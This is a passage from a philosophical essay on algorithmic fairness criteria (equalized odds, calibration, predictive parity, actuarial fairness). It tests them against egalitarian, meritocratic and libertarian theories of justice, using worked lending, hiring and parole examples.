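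An egalitarian can reply that equality makes a situation better in one respect even when it makes it worse overall. This is a reason to value equality, but not to impose equal rates regardless of the harm. Hardt and colleagues offered a more practical argument when they introduced equalized odds. The criterion makes the lender pay for poor predictions about a disadvantaged group, which gives the lender a reason to improve them. Our bank gives up about 14% of its profit, and could recover some of it by collecting better information about applicants in B. The argument is good where better information exists and the bank can afford it, but until the bank collects it, 17 repayers in A are also worse off.

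Loans may also help some people at others' expense. If shopkeepers from both groups compete, a shopkeeper in A who gets a loan may take customers from one in B, and refusing the loan would then benefit B. This applies to some business loans but hardly to cancer screening, where one patient's diagnosis doesn't harm another patient.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. If a regulator required every lender to approve at least 70% of repayers in each group, the bank could keep its lending to A unchanged and lend to 20 more people in B, of whom 4 would repay and 16 would default. Nobody in A would lose a loan, but a gap of 10 percentage points would remain, and the regulator would need a reason for choosing 70% rather than 60% or 80%. It would also still be unclear whether the 16 people who default are better off for having borrowed.

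### Past injustice and future luck

Equalized odds inherits any errors in the outcomes that an auditor uses. Suppose the bank adopts the policy in the table, and an investigation then finds that 30 low scorers in B who were recorded as defaulters would have repaid. With this correction, the two groups have the same base rate. According to the original records, the bank approves 69% of repayers in each group, but it actually approves only 57% of those in B. Correcting the records would not remove the effects of any past injustice that made B's members more likely to default.

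Timing is also a problem. People usually deserve things for what they have done, and Leben describes desert theorists as concerned purely with past behaviour, but repayment lies in the future when the bank decides. Suppose two applicants have the same job, savings and credit history. A year later, one loses her job when her factory closes and defaults, while the other, who works elsewhere, repays. Equalized odds places them in different comparison classes and lets the bank favour people who will repay over people who will default. If the outcome measures desert, the first applicant was less deserving when she applied because of a factory closure that happened a year later.

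Heidari and colleagues give an example that counts against treating the outcome as a measure of desert, although they use it to defend the assumptions behind predictive parity. The law holds equally drunk drivers equally accountable for the risk they create, even though only a few of them cause accidents, because luck largely determines which ones do.

A defender might treat repayment as evidence of a quality that applicants already have, such as reliability. Some reliable people will default and some unreliable people will repay, but the luck may even out over many borrowers. That works if bad luck strikes both groups equally often. If B's members have less secure jobs, B's average repayment rate will reflect their worse luck as well as their reliability.

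An auditor can also use equalized odds to check afterwards whether mistakes fell more heavily on one group, without supposing that anyone deserved to be treated according to what happened later. This interpretation is more plausible in criminal justice. Detaining a defendant who would otherwise have committed a crime may protect the public, but he can't deserve punishment for a crime he has not committed.

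### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that even this use is mistaken, because equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. He imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organizers don't know people's heights but can measure their strides, and they exclude anyone whose stride reaches a certain length. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Among people who are short enough, the rule wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women (20%) and 40 of the 80 men (50%).

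The men's rate is higher because more men have long strides and fewer are short enough for the trip, not because the organizers overestimate men's heights. To equalize the rates, the organizers would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride, even though those men are just as likely to be too tall.

Long sees the same pattern in the COMPAS figures from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.9%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%) had been labelled high risk. Overall, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, and a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Long does not conclude that using COMPAS is fair. He notes, for instance, that it is presented as a measure of reoffending but has data only on rearrests.

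Long thinks that every decision based on a prediction exposes people to a risk of error. A fair procedure, in his view, sets a threshold for acting on the prediction that gives proper weight to the interests of each person exposed. Given such a threshold, he thinks fairness requires calibration, while equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient. He also considers a case in which the prediction brings a benefit. If officials gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a much higher threshold for black defendants than for white ones. Brian Hedden later argued against nearly all the group criteria except calibration.

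The bank's policy under equalized odds is open to the same objection. It refuses 21 people in A who each have an 80% chance of repaying, and lends to 14 people in B who each have a 20% chance. If one of the 21 asked why she had been refused, she would learn that the bank had drawn lots among people in A with her score and approved everyone in B with the same score.

But a gap in false positive rates can also have a cause that matters for fairness. A calibrated tool with a single threshold usually produces the higher rate in the group with the higher base rate, though Long is wrong to say that it must. A model that predicted perfectly for one group would have a false positive rate of zero in that group, whatever the base rate. A gap may therefore result from poorer information about one group, perhaps because nobody tried to collect better information. An innocent defendant in that group could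 reasonably complain that better information would have cleared him. Long's argument is still a reason not to close the gap by using different thresholds for different groups, which would not improve the information.

### Estimating the decision that people deserved

If recorded outcomes are a poor measure of desert, one might try to estimate desert itself. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, define the "desert decision", Y*, as the decision a person rightfully deserves given his or her actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody observes Y*. The records contain only past decisions, such as whether an employer called an applicant for interview, and those decisions may have been biased. In the lending example, by contrast, the outcome Y records what the borrower does, not what the bank decided. Y* depends on traits applicants already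 have, so it avoids the problem of future luck.

The method needs three assumptions:

- People with the same relevant traits are equally likely to deserve the favourable decision, whatever their group.
- Unfairness runs only one way. Decision-makers turned away some deserving members of the disadvantaged group and favoured some undeserving members of the advantaged group, but never the reverse.
- Some recorded trait helps to predict who deserves the favourable decision but does not affect how often decision-makers discriminate or show favour.

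Take the quality q of a résumé, strong or weak, as that trait. Let τ(q) be the share of applicants who deserve a call, δ the share of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group whom employers pass over, and φ the share of undeserving applicants in the advantaged group whom they call anyway. Among people alike in their other traits, the observed callback rates are then:

disadvantaged group: τ(q)(1 − δ)

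advantaged group: τ(q) + (1 − τ(q))φ

With two levels of quality, this gives four equations in four unknowns. Suppose employers call 45% of strong and 30% of weak applicants in the disadvantaged group, and 64% of strong and 46% of weak applicants in the advantaged group. In the only solution, 60% of strong and 40% of weak applicants deserve a call. Employers pass over 25% of the deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and call 10% of the undeserving applicants in the advantaged group.

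Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an American experiment, published in 2004, in which researchers sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. The method estimates that 1.6% of all the decisions differed from the deserved one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85% to 2.36%. Half the résumés had each kind of name, so the first two assumptions alone imply that the share of unfair decisions is half the 3.2-point gap. The full method also estimates where the unfairness occurred. For one cluster of roughly 100 to 200 applicants, almost all seeking jobs as sales representatives, it estimated a chance of about 60% that employers would pass over a deserving black applicant.

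The third assumption would fail if an employer discriminated less against outstanding applicants than against ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations that violated the second assumption, in which decision-makers turned away 10% of the deserving members of the advantaged group and favoured 10% of the undeserving members of the disadvantaged group. The nominal 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only about 84% or 85% of the time, depending on the sample size. The researchers recommend checking how much the results change under such violations.

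The method also probably does not measure desert. The paper describes Y* as the decision that people would have received without unfairness, meaning bias for or against a group. If employers prefer applicants with expensive educations, and this preference is equally strong for every race, the method counts it as part of what applicants deserve. This is closer to formal equality of opportunity than to reward for effort. In the paper's loan example, the relevant traits include annual income. A bank that followed the example would conclude that people with low incomes deserve fewer loans, but data on past lending cannot show whether they do.

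## Calibration, merit and accurate assessment

Calibration within groups fits a meritocratic view, under which a bank should lend to the applicants most likely to repay, regardless of how they became good borrowers. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes meritocratic fairness as requiring that similarly qualified people get similar results and that better-qualified people come first.

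Neither rule works unless the bank can compare qualifications across groups. Suppose it has one loan left and two applicants, one in A with a score of 0.65 and one in B with a score of 0.60. If the scores are calibrated, the applicant in A is the better risk. But if people in B with a score of 0.60 repay 70% of the time, the bank will pick the worse borrower.

The meritocratic view requires a single cutoff for everyone as well as calibrated scores, because calibration alone does not determine whom the bank should approve. When scores are calibrated, the expected number of repayments is the sum of the borrowers' scores. A bank with a fixed number of loans therefore maximizes expected repayments by lending to the applicants with the highest scores.

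This view avoids the problem of future luck that the desert reading of equalized odds faces, because a score depends only on what the bank knows when it decides. The view also produces a complete ranking, unlike Roemer's rule. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that an employer who ranks people only against others in similar circumstances cannot choose between the best candidates from different groups.

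### Test validity and blindness

The closest political theory is formal equality of opportunity, which holds that the best-qualified applicant should win. Arif Khan and colleagues argue that it requires "test validity", meaning that a test should measure relevant qualifications equally well in every social group. They say that the SAT, for example, overestimates the college potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and underestimates that of students who cannot. Such a test violates formal equality of opportunity even if its graders know nothing about the students.

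Calibration is a natural way to check for this kind of error. A college could compare how well tutored and untutored students who scored 1200 later did in their courses. If the untutored students did better, the same score would have meant different things for the two groups.

Arif Khan and colleagues go too far when they apply test validity to lending. They say disparate impact, where decisions are skewed against one group, would mean the lender's test does not measure everyone's qualifications accurately. But unequal approval rates alone do not show that the test is inaccurate. Our bank's rates are unequal even though its scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

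Computer scientists usually express formal equality of opportunity as "fairness through blindness", deleting protected attributes such as race and gender from the data. Heidari and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Deleting an attribute often fails to hide it, because a model can reconstruct it from other features. Deletion can still have some effect, and Arif Khan and colleagues cite the American "Ban the Box" campaign, which seeks laws to stop employers asking about criminal history when they first screen applicants.

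Blindness can conflict with test validity. If untutored students with a score of 1200 do as well at college as tutored students with 1280, a college that doesn't know which applicants were tutored will underestimate the untutored ones. It needs more information about applicants to judge their qualifications accurately.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a case in which a forecaster cannot be both blind to group membership and calibrated for each group. Everyone in one room has a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and everyone in another has a coin with a 30% chance. The coins have no labels, so the room is the only evidence of a coin's bias. If the rooms are the same size, a forecaster who ignores them can do no better than give everyone a score of 0.2, which is too high for one room and too low for the other. Hedden would be inclined to give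 up blindness rather than calibration. The statistician Sharad Goel similarly warns, in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that excluding protected attributes can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

If the aim is to find the best qualified, accuracy seems more important than blindness. But some people value blindness because they think nobody should be judged by the average of their race or sex. If a college raises its estimates for everyone from poor schools and lowers them for everyone from rich schools, it will overestimate the few from poor schools who had tutors and underestimate the few from rich schools who did not. Similarly, the Ban the Box campaign would want employers to ignore a criminal record at the first stage of hiring even if it helped to predict performance at work.

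### Predictive parity as luck egalitarianism

Heidari and colleagues instead connect predictive parity, the counterpart of calibration for yes/no predictions, to luck egalitarianism. In their Proposition 4, they state that predictive parity is equivalent to Roemer's rule if the prediction is treated as what a person deserves (D = Ŷ) and the outcome as what they get (A = Y).

They defend the first assumption with the case of the drunk drivers, whom the law judges by risk and not by results. The case gives a good reason not to let luck in the outcome determine what people deserve, but it does not show that people are responsible for every risk a model assigns them. The driver chose to drink, whereas a borrower may be a poor risk because of low wages he did not choose.

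To show that both assumptions can hold together, Heidari and colleagues describe an online course with a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year before trying again. To help students decide when to take the exam, a model uses data on how they have studied to predict whether they will pass. Passing is the benefit, and the prediction has no value in itself. Heidari and colleagues consider it plausible to hold students responsible for their chances, because the predictions depend on how the students studied. They conclude that students whom the model expects to pass should be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

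That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not require luck egalitarianism. Students rely on the prediction as advice, and the advice should be equally reliable for everyone. A luck egalitarian would ask why some students had studied less, since one may have had a full-time job and another no job. The first assumption also makes desert depend on the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a student will fail because they study in an unusual way, the student counts as deserving less.

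The proof itself has a weak step, which the lending example makes visible. For every rank π within a group and any two sets of circumstances z and z′, Roemer's rule requires:

P(U ≤ u | z, Π = π) = P(U ≤ u | z′, Π = π)

Here U = Y − Ŷ. Heidari and colleagues observe that a yes/no prediction has only two values, and infer that there are only two ranks. They therefore replace the rank with the prediction:

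P(Y − Ŷ ≤ u | z, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y − Ŷ ≤ u | z′, Ŷ = ŷ)

Everyone in a comparison now has the same ŷ, so adding it to both sides gives predictive parity.

But ranks run from 0 to 1, and equal ranks need not mean equal predictions. With half of A and a third of B scoring high, and ties broken at random, the applicants at the 60th percentile of each group are in different situations:

| At the 60th percentile | Group A | Group B |
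|---|---|---|
| Prediction Ŷ | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of repaying | 80% | 20% |
| Advantage U = Y − Ŷ | 0 (80%) or −1 (20%) | 0 (80%) or 1 (20%) |

The two applicants have equal ranks but different prospects of advantage, so the bank violates Roemer's rule while satisfying predictive parity. The same is true at every rank between the 50th and 67th percentiles, which covers 50 people in each group.

The same problem arises whenever a bank approves some people and refuses others in both groups, but at different rates. At some ranks, it then approves people in one group and refuses people in the other. Those it approves can only have an advantage of 0 or −1, and those it refuses can only have an advantage of 0 or 1. Roemer's rule requires the two distributions to match, which is possible only if everyone at those ranks has an advantage of 0, meaning that the predictions about them are always right.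 Applying the rule at the remaining ranks then requires every other prediction to be right too, so only a perfect predictor satisfies it. When approval rates are equal, people at the same rank get the same prediction in both groups, and the proposition holds.

The proof's algebra would be correct if everyone with a positive prediction were given the top rank, whether they make up 1% or 99% of their group. But ranks would then no longer adjust for differences between the groups' distributions, which was Roemer's reason for using them. The resulting principle, that people with the same prediction should fare equally well whatever their group, is much closer to test validity than to luck egalitarianism.

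### Hedden's coins

Hedden offers the best-known argument that calibration has a special status among the group criteria. He asks when an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their membership in a group. In his main example, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms. Each coin has a label giving its chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The argument has three premises:

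1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. The coin algorithm is perfectly fair. It uses only the label, which is clearly the relevant evidence and has nothing to do with the room, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well.
3. The coin algorithm can violate every one of the group criteria except calibration.

It follows that calibration is the only one that could be necessary. Hedden considers eleven criteria and shows that the other ten can fail together, even when base rates are equal. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results include these:

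| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |

Room A has clearer cases, with labels further from 0.5, so the algorithm makes fewer mistakes there. It is still calibrated, because anyone with a label of 0.6 has a 60% chance of heads in either room. But it violates predictive parity, the yes/no counterpart of calibration, so someone who wants a score to mean the same for everyone has reason to support calibration but not necessarily predictive parity.

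Critics have mostly questioned how much the example proves about people. Hedden accepts that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence anyone's chances. He replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is unnecessary, and that the result does not depend on coins. If we took a calibrated model of loan defaults and assigned the borrowers to rooms at random, the model could still fail the other criteria without being unfair to anyone because of their room.

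This refutes the claim that equal error rates are necessary for fairness between any two groups. Few defenders of equal error rates need that claim. Loi and colleagues apply their principle only to groups that matter in many areas of social life, which excludes groups formed by randomly assigning people to rooms. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, and that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems. One important difference is that a coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, whereas a credit score usually gives the average for people with similar records.

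In his brief positive case for calibration, Hedden says that if a score indicated different probabilities in different groups, using it would seem to treat people differently because of their group. Lippert-Rasmussen disputes this in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, arguing that in ordinary settings such as hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Hedden thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. He also suggests that fairness may require only the looser version, on which a score indicates the same probability in each group, and that matching the score to the true probability is a matter of accuracy.

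### Which group gives a score its meaning?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot make a score mean the same for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight equal-sized groups. The table shows the share of each group who turn out positive.

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
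|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people with a score of 8, the average probability is 80% for black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. This indicates a probability of 80% if we consider only her race or only her age, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider all three.

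Philosophers call this the reference class problem. To estimate the probability for one person, we have to decide which group's statistics to use, and there is no generally accepted method for doing so. Hu argues that people who say calibration by race makes Emily's score mean the same as a black man's assume, without argument, that race is the right reference class. Checking more groups helps but cannot solve the problem completely, because for any imperfect model we can define a group of only the people it is wrong about, and the scores will not be calibrated for that group.

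She adds that a general solution would make calibration unnecessary as a safeguard against misreading scores. If we knew the right reference class for each person, we could look up the probability directly.

The coin example avoids this because the label contains all the relevant information, so learning someone's age or sex would not change the forecast. Hu also rejects Hedden's account of what goes wrong when calibration fails, arguing that a model that combines many features does not treat Emily *as* a woman or *as* a white person, and that no statistic can establish which of her groups explains an error in her score.

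A case by the philosopher Benjamin Eva, which Hu discusses, shows a problem with the view that fairness concerns only certain important groups. Among drivers with a risk score of 1/20, the true risk is 1/40 for old drivers and 3/80 for young ones, so the score is unfavourable to the old. Another score errs in their favour, and Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to old drivers overall. Hu replies that this is little comfort to a safe old driver whose score is too high.

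Calibration is still useful if her argument is right, and she does not claim otherwise. If high scorers in B repaid more often than high scorers in A, the bank would have found an error it could correct. Her argument is a stronger objection to the idea that each applicant has a fixed level of merit that an accurate score reveals. Emily's expected performance depends on what the assessor takes into account, so who counts as best qualified depends on it too.

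### Calibrated scores that ignore the evidence

A lender can use this freedom to treat people badly while remaining calibrated. Suppose our bank stops looking at credit histories and scores applicants only by neighbourhood. In each group, 60% of applicants from the North would repay, and 30% of those from the South would. Group A has 200 applicants in the North and 100 in the South, while group B has 100 in the North and 200 in the South. The bank gives everyone in the North a score of 0.6 and everyone in the South a score of 0.3, and lends to those above 0.5.

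These scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the bank applies one cutoff without asking about group membership. It lends to 200 people in A and 100 in B. Among people who would have repaid, it refuses 30 of 150 in A and 60 of 120 in B, up from 40 in B under its present model. The policy is a form of redlining. It also loses money, since defaults rise from 50 to 120 and repayments fall from 200 to 180, but a prejudiced lender might accept that.

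Goel, who has written on the limits of calibration with Sam Corbett-Davies, says that it provides "little guarantee that decisions are equitable". He argues that it is often preferable to treat people who pose similar risks similarly. A meritocrat can agree, and can object to the neighbourhood scores because an applicant in the South with an excellent credit history is better qualified than many applicants in the North, yet the bank has refused to look at her qualifications. The meritocratic view therefore has to require assessors to use the relevant evidence they have.

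Formal equality of opportunity does not specify how much an assessor must spend to find out who is best qualified, so it is less clear what assessors should do when they have little evidence about one group. If the bank had credit histories only for A, it could give everyone in B a score of 0.4, the group's base rate. The scores would be calibrated, but with a cutoff of 0.5 nobody in B would get a loan, including the 100 people whom a credit check would have shown to be good risks.

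### How advantage compounds

Egalitarians have a further objection that applies even to perfectly accurate assessments. Arif Khan and colleagues divide it into a "before" problem and an "after" problem. Before a competition, privileged people can turn their advantages into qualifications, as the wealthy families did in Williams's warrior society. Afterwards, the winners receive training and experience that help them win again.

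They illustrate the combination with investment banking. Suppose a bank gives women smaller portfolios and promotes them more slowly. When it later holds an open competition for a senior post, the men win because by then they are better qualified. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering". American law forbids racial discrimination in on-the-job training, but it doesn't forbid preferring people who are more skilled because of the training they received. A calibrated score would accurately reflect the difference in skill but would not show its cause.

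Pokharel and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how such advantages develop over generations. Two groups of equal size contain people of "high" and "low" type, and a college has places for less than half of the population. The college identifies everyone's type without error and admits high types first. If there are more high types than places, it admits the same share of them from each group. If places are left over, it admits the same share of low types from each group. They prove that this is the only non-random rule that puts merit first, satisfies equalized odds and fills every place.

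People who attend college are of high type in the next generation with probability p. High types who don't attend remain high with a much smaller probability, and low types who don't attend remain low. If the college has places for 30% of the population and p is 90%, the share of high types in both groups tends towards 27%, even if one group starts with a much higher share.

This is encouraging for meritocrats, but the recovery is slow. With these numbers, the model's equations imply that a small gap near the equilibrium shrinks by about 14% per generation, so it takes about five generations to halve. New gaps also keep arising by chance. In simulations with only ten people in each group and places for a tenth of them, nearly all the high types belonged to one group at some point.

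The results change if people who miss out on college benefit from belonging to the more successful group, perhaps because its members hire one another. Pokharel and colleagues add a small probability, ε, to their chance of being high type in the next generation. Any such advantage makes the gap permanent on average. If high types who miss out would otherwise always become low, the trailing group eventually has no high types at all once ε reaches:

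2α(1 − p) / (1 − 2α)

Here α is the share of the population that the college can admit. With α at 30% and p at 90%, the threshold is 15%. A more realistic simulation, in which ability varied continuously, gave less extreme results. Two groups of 500 started out identical, and college raised ability by 1 point on average. A 0.06-point advantage for the leading group's other members was enough to give that group about 60% of the places in the long run.

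The model cannot be used to estimate how large such advantages are in real societies. It does show that inequality between groups that began the same can last even when selection is accurate and even-handed. A meritocrat could fairly reply that the networks are at fault, since the gap fades without them. But the college's admissions still reflect the networks' effects, and each generation's admissions affect who is qualified in the next. The problem is not limited to calibration, because the college also satisfies equalized odds in every generation. In the simulations, adding places reduces the gap but does not remove it.

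Arif Khan and colleagues suggest that employers can combine merit with the distribution of opportunities. In their example, a law firm that needs certified paralegals shortlists everyone who has the certificate and chooses whom to interview by lottery. The firm gives up some expected performance because it ignores differences above the minimum, but everyone it hires can do the job. A similar lottery at the investment bank would help the women who met the minimum standard despite their smaller portfolios, but not those whom earlier discrimination had kept below it.

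## The libertarian position and unconstrained prediction

Egalitarians, meritocrats and defenders of desert all hold that some trait must justify a difference between two applicants, though they disagree about which one. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, rejected the search for such a trait. He distinguished historical principles, under which the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about, from end-state principles, under which it depends only on who has what. He also called a principle patterned if it requires people's shares to vary with some trait, such as need, merit or effort. Rewarding past effort is both historical and patterned. His own entitlement theory, which he summarized as "From each as they choose, to each as they are chosen," is historical but not patterned. Under this theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired from an unowned state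 or received through a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it.

His main argument against patterns concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It begins with whichever distribution the reader thinks is just. A million fans then each choose to pay an extra 25 cents to watch Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. The new distribution no longer fits the pattern, even though the fans were free to spend the money, which was theirs. To preserve the pattern, someone would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the proceeds away.

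The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose the banks in a town lend to 150 of the 300 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, which satisfies demographic parity. Then 30 people each lend their own savings to a different friend in A whom the banks had refused. The lending rate is now 60% in A and 50% in B. To restore parity, the town would have to stop these loans or make somebody lend to 30 more people in B.

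Every parity criterion requires a pattern of this kind. Demographic parity requires one across all applicants, and equalized odds requires one among people with the same outcome. Calibration concerns scores rather than loans, but it too requires a fixed relation between the bank's predictions and what people do. A libertarian therefore has no justice-based reason to impose any of these criteria on a private lender. The bank may adopt one voluntarily, and if it promises its investors equal lending rates, it must keep that promise, just as it would have to keep a promise of unequal rates.

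Nozick applied similar reasoning to equal opportunity. If a woman chooses one suitor over another partly for his looks and intelligence, which he did nothing to earn, the rejected man has no right to assistance in competing with him. The comparison with lending is imperfect, because a loan can decide whether a family has a home, and banks choose borrowers by policy rather than affection. But Nozick's point is about rights, and needing the bank's money does not give an applicant a right to it. A libertarian can still despise a racist lender and refuse to deal with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later wrote that a society may use coercion only to enforce an "ethics of respect", which consists of rights against interference (negative rights).

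### A licence instead of a criterion

On Heidari and colleagues' libertarian reading of equal opportunity, a firm may use any algorithm and all the data it has, including race and gender, as long as it does not grossly violate anyone's privacy rights. None of the criteria in their framework corresponds to this position, because the position does not require any two rates to be equal. An auditor could check whether a bank complies only by asking how it obtained its money and data, which the lending table does not record.

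This freedom is wider than the freedom people usually associate with the political right. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) links right-wing ideas of fairness to ignoring protected attributes and left-wing ideas to affirmative action. A libertarian would let a private bank ignore race, lower its cutoff for B out of a sense of justice, or raise it out of prejudice.

Arif Khan and colleagues deny that libertarianism is a form of equal opportunity, because it equalises nothing and does not try to remove arbitrary barriers to achievement. They compare it to the board game Monopoly, in which players may exploit any lucky roll as long as they don't cheat. The claim that libertarianism equalises nothing is slightly too strong, since it gives everyone the same rights against force and fraud. But two people with identical rights can have very different chances of getting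 a loan, so Khan and colleagues are right that libertarianism does not equalise opportunities in the sense that the fairness criteria measure.

### Leben's base-rate rule

Leben does offer a libertarian criterion. He treats a group's base rate as its "investment" in the classification, and lets error rates differ between groups as long as the difference does not exceed the existing gap in base rates. Such gaps may come from bad luck or oppression, but on this view the classifier is not responsible for correcting them. Its designers must only avoid making them larger. (Yeom and Tschantz's test for disparity amplification has a similar aim, but it compares the gap in base rates with the gap in predictions, not in errors.)

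In his invented parole example, 290 of 600 white prisoners and 140 of 200 black prisoners would reoffend. Leben states the rule once as a gap and once as a formula about shares, in which a group's share is its rate divided by the sum of both groups' rates. His figures give these results:

| | White prisoners | Black prisoners | Gap (points) | Black prisoners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48.3% | 70.0% | 21.7 | 59% |
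| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 9.7% | 16.7% | 7.0 | 63% |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 6.9% | 35.7% | 28.8 | 84% |

The tool's treatment of prisoners who would not reoffend is acceptable if we compare gaps, because the 7.0-point gap in false positive rates is smaller than the 21.7-point gap in base rates. Under the formula, however, it is unfair to the black prisoners among them, whose 63% share of the false positive rates exceeds their 59% share of the base rates. Even equal false positive rates can be unfair under the formula. If both groups had a rate of 10%, each would have a 50% share, which is more than the white prisoners' 41% share of the base rates. Comparing gaps fits Leben's stated aim better, since he says that a libertarian should object only to inequality beyond what already exists.

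Even that version is hard to defend as libertarian. In the parole example, the gap that violates it is the one among reoffenders, where the tool's mistakes help black prisoners get parole more often than white prisoners. The idea of an investment is also strained. In Leben's joint venture, Alice's larger contribution earns her a larger share of the proceeds, but a group of prisoners "contributes" a higher rate of reoffending, which makes a higher rate of wrongful labelling acceptable.

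Leben credits the principle to the novelist Ayn Rand and cites Nozick only on compensation for harm. The principle does not match Nozick's theory. Leben says that under classic libertarianism, a 50–50 split between Alice and Bob would be as wrong as a 70–30 split, because Alice contributed three dollars and Bob two, so the split should be 60–40. For Nozick, any of these splits is just if Alice and Bob freely agreed to it. Proportion to contribution is a pattern, and voluntary agreements can upset it just as the fans' payments did. Groups also make no agreements about their base rates. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), which repeats Leben's rule under the name "Libertarian Proportionalism", lists the difficulty of gaining consent as a practical problem, especially for groups. On Nozick's account it is more than a practical problem, because consent is what makes a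 transfer just.

In the lending example, the base rates of A and B differ by 10 points, but the bank refuses 20% of A's repayers and 33.3% of B's, a gap of 13.3 points. This policy violates Leben's rule. Nozick would instead ask whether the bank was entitled to the money it lent.

### Why libertarians need not want accurate scores

Libertarianism does not in itself require a lender's scores to be calibrated. A lender that wants to make money has good reason to want accurate scores, but that reason comes from its aims, not its rights. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that a libertarian employer may ignore job-relevant qualifications. A bank owner may likewise lend only to members of his church, or score everyone by neighbourhood and accept the extra defaults. If he has partners, he needs their agreement. If he sells the scores to other lenders and tells them that 0.8 means an 80% chance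 of repayment, inaccurate scores may amount to fraud. Even in these cases, the applicant has no right to an accurate score.

Libertarians often add that lenders who turn away good borrowers will lose business to competitors. This prediction may be false where most customers share the lender's prejudice. It also does little to justify using race, since separate cutoffs for each race would have raised the lender's profit by only 0.7% in Hardt and colleagues' credit data. A libertarian would defend the lender's freedom to use separate cutoffs even if they added nothing to its profit.

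### Actuarial fairness

Insurance has its own criterion of fairness, which appeals to people with quite different politics. A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the claims that the insurer can expect from that customer:

premiumᵢ = E(claimsᵢ), for every customer i

Leaving aside administrative costs, a driver with a 5% chance of a $10,000 claim should pay $500, and one with a 2% chance should pay $200. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, trace the idea that premiums should equal expected claims to the economist Kenneth Arrow and discuss several reasons for it. The insurer and the customer exchange things of equal value, and people with the same risk pay the same price. Competition also pushes premiums down towards expected claims, and an insurer that charged less than that would eventually become insolvent.

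The alternative is community rating, in which everyone pays the same. With equal numbers of each type of driver, the premium would be $350. The safer drivers would pay $150 more than their expected claims, and many might leave. If they all left, the insurer would have to charge the others $500. Baumann and Loi therefore argue that community rating requires the state to force low-risk people to buy insurance at a price they would otherwise refuse. They accept that this can be justified in some cases, perhaps including health care, but not as a general requirement on private insurance. On the same grounds, they reject demographic parity for private premiums when groups differ in average risk.

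A libertarian, a defender of desert and an economist could all endorse the $500 premium. The libertarian would accept it because the insurer and the driver agreed to it, and would accept a $900 premium, or a free policy for the insurer's cousin, on the same grounds. Nozick does not require the two sides of an exchange to have equal value. A defender of desert might say that the driver should pay more because he drives recklessly, but that reason would not apply if his risk came from poor eyesight. The economist cares whether the price keeps the market working, and would prefer a uniform premium if pooling everyone cost less. *Premium Justice*, a law review article, also makes an egalitarian case for pricing by risk.

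These reasons can lead to different judgments of a law that changes prices. The European Court of Justice banned the use of sex in setting private insurance premiums from 2012, and Baumann and Loi report that premiums then rose for everyone. An economist's objection to the ban depends on whether they did rise. A libertarian would object even if premiums had fallen, and a luck egalitarian might accept some increase to stop people paying for a trait they did not choose.

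No one can check actuarial fairness directly, because an insurer observes a customer's claims but not the risk behind them. Any estimate of that risk also depends on which group the insurer compares the customer with, as Hu argued about calibrated scores. Baumann and Loi therefore recommend a form of calibration, under which men and women who pay the same premium should cost the insurer the same on average. They defend it only for private insurance that does not aim to subsidise people at higher risk. Their argument relies on both free exchange and treating like risks alike, so a libertarian can accept the premiums without accepting calibration as a test of fairness.

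### Bail, policing and the minimal state

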